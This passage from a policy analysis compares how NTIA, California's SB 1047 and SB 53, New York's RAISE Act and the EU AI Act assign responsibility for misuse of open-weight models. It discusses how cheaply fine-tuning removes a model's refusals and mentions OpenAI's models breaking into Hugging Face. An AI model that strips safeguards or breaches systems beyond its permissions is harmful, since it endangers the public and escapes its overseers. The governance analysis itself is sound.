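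When evidence is thin, it also matters who bears the burden of proof. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government imposed heavy restrictions, while MIRI wanted developers to be confident of safety before they published. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, NTIA's approach allows the release and MIRI's forbids it. Better measurement would make such cases rarer, but it can't settle who should bear the burden. NTIA's approach seems reasonable for most models, but it is harder to defend for a capability that could kill very large numbers of people, because a mistaken release could be far worse than a mistaken delay.

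### US policy in 2025 and later uses of the test

NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and President Trump revoked the order behind them on January 20, 2025. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release weights. It also directed NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. This was closest to the third policy in the 2024 report, promoting openness. The plan retained some of the monitoring policy by calling on a Commerce Department centre to evaluate leading models for national security risks, but it set no thresholds at which the results would lead to restrictions.

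Developers also applied the test themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues called this comparison a "moving target" and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without publishing comparable evaluations. Developers therefore faced no additional obstacles if they skipped the assessment.

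Tse and colleagues proposed a more structured version in November 2026. They would reserve the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. Models that match the best closed ones would go through standardised tests, and those well below them would get a lighter check. A drawback is that the same open-weight model could qualify for lighter checks only because a closed competitor had improved. The framework partly addresses this by setting fixed "red lines" for unacceptable dangers, which would halt a release however capable the closed models were, and by asking developers to review periodically how much risk has accumulated across releases.

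## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

While NTIA was collecting comments in Washington, California lawmakers were drafting binding duties. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and both houses approved an amended version in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Lawmakers rewrote the bill several times in those seven months, often because critics complained that open-weight developers could not comply with it. The drafts therefore help distinguish the duties these developers could not meet from those they merely disliked.

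### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to very large models. A "covered model" took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computation needed to qualify.

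The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight also counted. The bill did not cover ordinary fraud or fake sexual images.

SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener explained that the bill was meant to target marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond tools such as Google. The final wording excluded other covered models from this baseline, so a company could not excuse its release by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same information.

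The bill required a developer, before training, to protect the model from unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers. This clause combined weight security with the prevention of misuse. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down promptly, and to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the effects of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested only the version that refuses harmful requests would have broken this rule.

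The bill required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, take reasonable care to install safeguards, and try to make sure that investigators could trace harm back to the model. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The clause that mattered most for open weights barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

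Only the state's attorney general could sue over these duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. The bill voided licence terms that shifted this liability from the developer to downloaders.

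### The dispute over shutdown

The April 2024 text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta founded, took the clause to cover every copy and objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer has no control over a model once a third party has downloaded it. On that reading, an open-weight developer could not meet the shutdown requirement.

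Wiener read the clause differently. In the May letter he wrote that the duty applied only while a model was in the developer's possession and ended once the developer open-sourced it. He called the provision friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. Whoever was right about the intention, wording that allowed both readings was a poor basis for penalties in the millions.

On June 5 lawmakers replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, and excluded copies obtained under a standard public licence. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusion hard to interpret. That month the Assembly's privacy committee proposed simpler language in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), under which a full shutdown would cover "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee said companies could build the shutdown capability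 into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so that downloaded models would contain no kill switch.

That draft had a flaw too. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source AI companies, pointed out in a letter to Wiener that "controlled" limited only the derivatives, so the duty still applied to every covered model, wherever it was. The firm was right about the grammar, but the danger was probably smaller than the letter implied, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the developer did not control a copy on a stranger's computer. The final bill removed the doubt by applying "controlled by a developer" to the model as well.

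The critics therefore won this dispute, and some of the bill's supporters noticed that the change had weakened the clause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) that open weights "cannot comply with the actual safety need" behind the clause and had received an exemption. An open-weight developer could easily have obeyed the final version, since it had to be able to switch off only its own copies. But if a published model had turned out to be dangerous, the clause would have done almost nothing about the copies already downloaded. The bill separately required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but most people who run a downloaded model need far less than that.

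### Who answers for a modified model

The rules on derivative models were a harder problem for open-weight developers than the shutdown requirement, which got most of the attention. Under the April text, a modified copy counted as a derivative no matter how much someone had changed it. The original developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not enable anyone to produce a derivative with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought these rules could make a company liable for largely unrelated models that others trained on top of its own.

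Lawmakers answered by setting a point at which responsibility moved to the person doing the fine-tuning, and they changed that point twice.

| Version (2024) | Copies covered by the shutdown duty | When a fine-tuner becomes responsible | Standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | All copies held by "a person" | Never | Reasonable assurance |
| June 5 | Those held by the original developer or a computing cluster, except under standard public licences | Above 25% of the original training computation | Reasonable assurance |
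| Committee draft, June 18 | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations | Reasonable assurance |
| Final, August | Only those the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Reasonable care |

The $10 million condition was added in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that it protected people who made smaller changes to open models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could lower that figure.

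The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill did not define reasonable assurance beyond stating that it did not mean certainty. Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. A developer that did well on these factors could have defended itself even if a catastrophe followed.

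Suppose a company spends $150 million to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $200 fine-tuning a copy until it stops refusing harmful requests. An attacker then uses the copy's precise instructions to disable a power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

The attacker has committed a crime under existing law. The stranger is far below the threshold and has no duties under SB 1047, although other laws might apply. The company does have duties, but it would be liable only if the attorney general showed that it broke them, for example by never testing what the model could do without its refusals, and that its model materially helped the attacker. If an ordinary person could have found the same instructions in a public source, the damage would not count as a critical harm. If it lost the case, the company could face a penalty of up to $15 million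 for a first violation, plus damages.

Now suppose the stranger is a start-up that spends $40 million and uses 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune its copy. The start-up is then the developer of a new covered model, so it needs its own protocol, tests and audits, and it must not release the model if the risk is unreasonable. If someone uses this version to attack the grid, the start-up is liable for any failure to take reasonable care. The original company had no duty to guard against that version, because a model fine-tuned above the threshold is no longer a derivative. But the attorney general could still argue that the company's original release was unreasonably dangerous and materially enabled the attack, and victims could sue the company under ordinary negligence law.

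Both conditions matter. If computing became so cheap that the same fine-tuning cost $9 million, the start-up would no longer count as a developer.

The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* at a cost of more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the stranger's $200 version was not a derivative, and a company's lawyers might have argued that the duties concerning derivatives did not apply to it. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the protocol had to address fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, but a court would have had to decide.

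The threshold also tracked danger poorly, because it measured how much computation the second developer had used, and removing a model's refusals takes very little. In June, the Assembly committee noted that GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Yet the original developer would remain responsible for a modified model until someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

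Few people would have reached that threshold. Andreessen Horowitz could identify only three existing models, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1, whose entire training had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards in 2026 reportedly cost $1,200, about one eight-thousandth of the bill's $10 million threshold. In nearly every realistic case of misuse, the bill would therefore have left responsibility with the company that published the weights.

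There is a good argument for this, since the publisher is the only party that can test the model before strangers have it, and the final bill asked for reasonable care rather than the guarantee that worried the committee. A developer can run a worst-case test before deciding whether to publish, but if the result is alarming, the developer may have no lawful way to publish the weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* made this point about Meta's Llama models. It concluded that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights, and noted that some supporters thought the bill should work that way. A rule with that effect is workable, although people who want open releases have good reason to oppose it.

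### What the critics said

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that developers could not predict every use of their models and should not be liable for misuse. She also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that could be shut down. Wiener answered the same shutdown claim in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), repeating that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. His answer largely resolves the worry about shutdowns but not the one about liability, since developers kept their duties concerning cheaply modified copies.

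Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wrote in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the bill was an attack on open source. He thought lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a related distinction between releasing a model and deploying it. He argued that weights do nothing until someone uses them in a system, so the law should apply to the system.

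This argument is persuasive for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, because there is a business to inspect. It is less persuasive for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Someone who is building a biological weapon will not submit an application for review, and punishment afterwards would come too late for the victims. The same reply applies to Andreessen Horowitz's argument that federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

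Meta objected that a company could not publish a model without accepting legal risk for what others did with it, and Mozilla was also concerned about the effect on open-source development. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that much of this opposition came from a fear that companies like Meta would close their models and leave small firms with nothing to build on. Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that people could already sue the developer of a model of any size under ordinary negligence law. SB 1047 was narrower because it covered only the largest models and only the attorney general could enforce it.

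Andreessen Horowitz countered that contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That helps a developer against claims by its own customers, but it would not help much against claims by the victims of an attack, who have signed no such contract.

The firm also argued that compliance would favour large companies. It wrote that start-ups would need expensive outside lawyers and that even early-stage companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that to pay for training, which does not show that any single model cost that much. The firm also claimed in the letter that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the duties fell only on developers, and making a small change did not make someone a developer.

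In the letter, the firm also objected that executives would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, that the attorney general could seek the deletion of a model, and that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost. Two weeks later, perhaps in response, the sponsors announced that they had removed the perjury provision and the explicit mention of deletion, and added the $10 million minimum cost.

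One disagreement concerned foreign developers. Wiener said the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and neither did the final version. In practice, the state could have put pressure on a company with Californian customers or offices, but it would have had little power over a foreign laboratory that only posted its weights online.

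Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after lawmakers amended it to include several of the company's suggestions, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed it.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computation. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. The message does not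 mention open weights, derivative models or the shutdown duty.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had criticized the bill both for doing too little and for going too far, and had not raised these objections while there was time to amend it.

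The reasons Newsom gave for the veto would apply equally if every model were closed, although lobbying by open-source advocates may well have influenced him. The veto therefore doesn't prove that misuse rules cannot work for open models, though it is sometimes taken as proof.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It kept the 10^26 threshold, despite his earlier objection to regulating by size, and placed its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) postpones dealing with that objection, conceding in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

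Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes catastrophic risks as those of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must also publish a report on its capabilities. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

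| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Protect the model and the derivatives the developer controls | Explain in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Safety plan | Follow a protocol and hire an outside auditor every year | Publish and follow a framework, with no compulsory yearly audit |
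| Dangerous models | Do not release if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Models modified by others | Take reasonable care over derivatives below the fine-tuning threshold | No specific duty |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53's framework must cover protection of "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This duty therefore ends when the developer publishes the weights. SB 53 also separates theft from misuse, which SB 1047 had put in the same clause.

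An open-weight developer can meet every requirement of SB 53, since the law does not require it to recall a model, monitor users or take responsibility for their modifications. This leniency is also the law's main weakness, because a company could publish a model that becomes dangerous once someone removes its refusals, provided that the company followed its own framework and described its assessment honestly. The law does at least require companies to put their standards in writing, so the state and the public can hold them to those standards.

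Leaving derivatives out also makes people who build on open models depend on what the original developer chooses to tell them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, and more than 60% had permissive licences, which place few restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues recommend that each model come with a standard record of which models it descends from and how it behaves in safety tests, which a developer can supply when it publishes the weights. Most of these models are too small to fall under California's disclosure rules.

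New York also retreated from a prohibition like the one in SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version also covered some models made by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

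The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with California's approach and removed the prohibition. New York did give its Department of Financial Services more power than California's law gives any regulator. The department can write detailed rules for developers and enforce them, so the state could tighten its requirements without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

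SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Federal action could still undo either law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), and Congress could override both laws with a federal one.

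## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union went further than California or New York. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of serious misuse, even if they publish the weights. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026.

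### Relief for open models, and how a model loses it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market is its "provider", even if the developer is based outside the EU. Uploading the weights to a public website counts as putting the model on the market.

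Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these last three duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do.

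A provider can try to limit misuse without losing the relief. The guidelines allow it to verify who downloads the model and to prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

The relief for open models concerns paperwork. The duties that deal with misuse apply only to models with "systemic risk", whose providers get no relief for being open. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of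 learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts.

The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot leave the category by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep managing. This rule is sensible for open weights, because a classification that depended on safeguards would be wrong as soon as someone removed them.

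However, the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. An open-weight model that trails the best closed models might fall outside the category even though the same capabilities would have put it there a year earlier. This resembles the problem of the rising baseline in marginal risk. The Commission could still choose to designate such a model.

The fixed threshold also has the opposite fault, because it catches more models as computing gets cheaper. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or add measures of capability.

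Distillation makes computation an even poorer guide. Under the guidelines, a company that distils another model doesn't have to count the computation used to train that model, though it must count the computation it uses to generate training data that it keeps private.

### What the code asks about misuse

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how to fulfil them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the part on safety and security in the resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

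Signatories must assess four risks for every systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. The first three are largely risks of misuse. For each of the four, the company defines measurable levels of danger and explains which it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin that allows for people getting around or switching off its safeguards, and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. If a risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

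The requirement that bears most directly on open weights is that safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and the company must take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy".

The second phrase reads more naturally as a demand for stronger safeguards from open-weight developers, because strangers with the weights can attack a model in more ways and nobody can stop them. It could also be read as leniency toward these developers, who have fewer safeguards available. The code's request that signatories interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, supports the stricter reading.

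Even on that reading, a developer can comply with the code. Monitoring requests is one of eight example safeguards, and the developer can choose among them. Others include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and letting vetted users try the model through an API before releasing the weights. Safeguards also need to be only as strong as the danger requires. If a model could not give serious help with an attack even after someone had removed all its refusals, its developer could publish the weights with weak safeguards. A more dangerous model would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and researchers would have to find out by experiment whether any exist. If none do, the developer has to withhold the weights.

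The company therefore needs to know what its model can do without safeguards. The code requires evaluators to use fine-tuning and other techniques to bring out the model's capabilities, and to be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also test how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks. The company then sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. In most cases outside evaluators must test the model too.

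Samwald and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days for most of these tests. This testing is a real expense for a small laboratory, but it costs very little compared with training a model with 10^25 operations. The code also lets small and medium-sized companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help.

These duties continue after release, when an open-weight developer can no longer see how people use the model. The code's monitoring methods include checking public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, collecting incident reports, and paying people who find flaws. None of these requires access to users' requests, so an open-weight developer could comply, though it would learn less than a company that runs its own service.

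It is less clear when this duty ends. Under the code, monitoring lasts until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A developer might delete its own download page for an open-weight model and claim to have retired it, even though thousands of copies were still in use. The AI Office should say whether it would accept that claim.

### When the duty to guard the weights ends

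The code separates misuse from theft more clearly than SB 1047 did, with one commitment on safeguards against misuse and another on the security of the weights. Signatories must protect weights against insiders and against a team of about ten experienced hackers with up to €1 million and several months to spend on the attack. They must keep a register of every copy, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, and limit how many people have access. If someone steals the weights, the company must report the breach within five days of learning of it.

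The security duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so an open-weight developer can comply with it. The misuse duties do not end at either point, so a developer that publishes a model must still have made it safe enough to publish.

A second exception applies to closed models. The security commitment does not cover a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what is free. Whenever a developer publishes a better open-weight model, the commitment therefore stops covering some closed models. A model as capable as GLM-5.3 could end coverage for many older closed models.

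The exception is reasonable for models that are worse at everything, but a closed model might be weaker than the best open one at programming and general knowledge and better at designing proteins. The code doesn't specify whether such a model counts as inferior. Since the code is meant to reduce systemic risk, a company should have to show that the open model is at least as good in every dangerous field before relaxing its security. The exception doesn't change the misuse duties, so a company whose weights are not worth stealing still has to assess how people could misuse its model.

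### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. California's abandoned bill instead set a fixed number of operations and a minimum cost.

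Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and publishes the weights. The one-third threshold is then 10^25 operations. Someone else fine-tunes a copy on 10 million tokens of harmful requests and helpful answers until it stops refusing. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the fine-tuning uses 6 × 100 billion × 10 million, or 6 × 10^18 operations, which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

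| Modification | Operations | Share of original training | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | 6 × 10^18 | 0.00002% | No |
| Extensive further training in biology | 9 × 10^24 | 30% | No |
| The same training, continued for longer | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |

Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the stranger can upload the stripped copy without testing it, documenting it or telling the Commission, though other laws still apply. A company that sold stripped models, as the start-up Abliteration does, would probably also fall below the threshold. If it offered the model as a chatbot, it might have separate duties under the Act, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, but that disclosure would not prevent misuse.

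The original developer remains responsible. The code lists a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed as a source of systemic risk, so before publishing the model, the developer had to consider that a stranger might remove them. The Commission also justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of a small one, and after the fine-tuning experiments since 2023, no developer could plausibly claim to be surprised when someone removes a model's refusals.

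The guidelines' one-third threshold is in tension with their own principle that a modifier becomes a provider when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing safeguards barely changes generality or capabilities, but it can greatly increase systemic risk. The threshold is only "indicative", so the Commission could try to treat someone who removes safeguards as a provider anyway. It would struggle to do so, because its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers when they exceed one third, and that most fine-tuning brings no such obligations.

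A generous threshold makes sense because many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own, as a Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes should not have to write a plan for preventing its use in nuclear terrorism. But the Commission could protect the hospital and still add a narrow second test for people who distribute a systemic-risk model after deliberately removing its safeguards. Anonymous hobbyists would probably ignore the test, but a company with customers and a bank account would find that harder. The test would need an exception for safety researchers, who remove safeguards to study the models.

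### What it means to recall published weights

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out the measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

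The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means taking measures to stop its further supply. Recalling it means taking measures to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled.

A developer could largely withdraw an open-weight model from official channels by deleting its own download, closing its API and asking sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope to remove other copies. The sites might agree, but the Commission could not use Article 93 to compel them, because it applies only to providers, and under the guidelines a site that hosts someone else's model is not its provider. Withdrawal would still affect many businesses, because they want a supported product and don't want to explain to their customers why they are using a model that regulators consider dangerous.

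Recall would achieve much less, because the developer cannot disable other people's copies. Often it could only publish a warning and ask people to delete them, because common open-source licences, including the Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, are irrevocable.

This does not put open-weight developers in an impossible legal position, because the definitions describe measures that *aim* at a result. A developer that had done everything in its power would have a good defence against a charge of negligence, though only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point. However, as with SB 1047's shutdown duty, the developer could comply fully while the people most likely to misuse the model kept their copies.

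The Commission's power is therefore most useful before publication. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate a model before release. It also learns from the early notification which models are coming. However, the code weakens this advantage by letting a signatory deliver its safety report as late as the day it releases the model. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

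A three-week delay is tolerable for a closed model because the company can still withdraw the model if officials find a serious problem in the report, but a developer can't withdraw weights that have been public for three weeks. The Commission could fix this by requiring the full report some weeks before a developer publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model. The developer could offer the model through an API in the meantime, so the rule would delay open release without forbidding it.

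### Who signed, and who objected

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the large Chinese open-weight developers was on the list. (The more than 180 organisations that the Commission counted in July 2026 had signed a different code, on transparency about AI-generated content.)

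PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, while the code adds detailed procedures and an explicit commitment not to proceed when the risks are unacceptable. But it is hard to see how a company could properly mitigate a risk while releasing a model it considered unacceptably dangerous. Neither complaint depended on Meta's models being open, so Kaplan was not arguing that open-weight release makes such rules unworkable.

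Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. It warns that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

In July 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations argued in a joint paper that people should not become subject to it merely by developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories. They also wanted requirements for large models to be proportionate and to take account of open development. They got much of what they asked for, and the 2025 guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* describes full or partial exemptions for research models and for free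 and open-source ones. The main exception is the systemic-risk rules, but few volunteer projects could afford to train a model large enough for those rules to apply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their special duties. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

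The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

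An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, but models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

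The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. The systemic-risk rules mostly miss this kind of misuse, because models far from the frontier can make such images. The ban applies to systems, so it is easier to enforce against an app or website that produces the images than against someone who has only posted a model's weights.

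The rules are hardest to enforce against foreign developers. A Chinese company that publishes a systemic-risk model in Europe has to appoint a representative there, and the Commission can fine it, but collecting the fine would be difficult if the company had no European business. The guidelines also let a developer outside the EU clearly exclude the European market. If a European company builds a product on the model anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, including assessing a model it did not train. This gives European businesses a strong reason to choose models whose developers comply, but it does not stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights.

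## Training methods meant to make safeguards last

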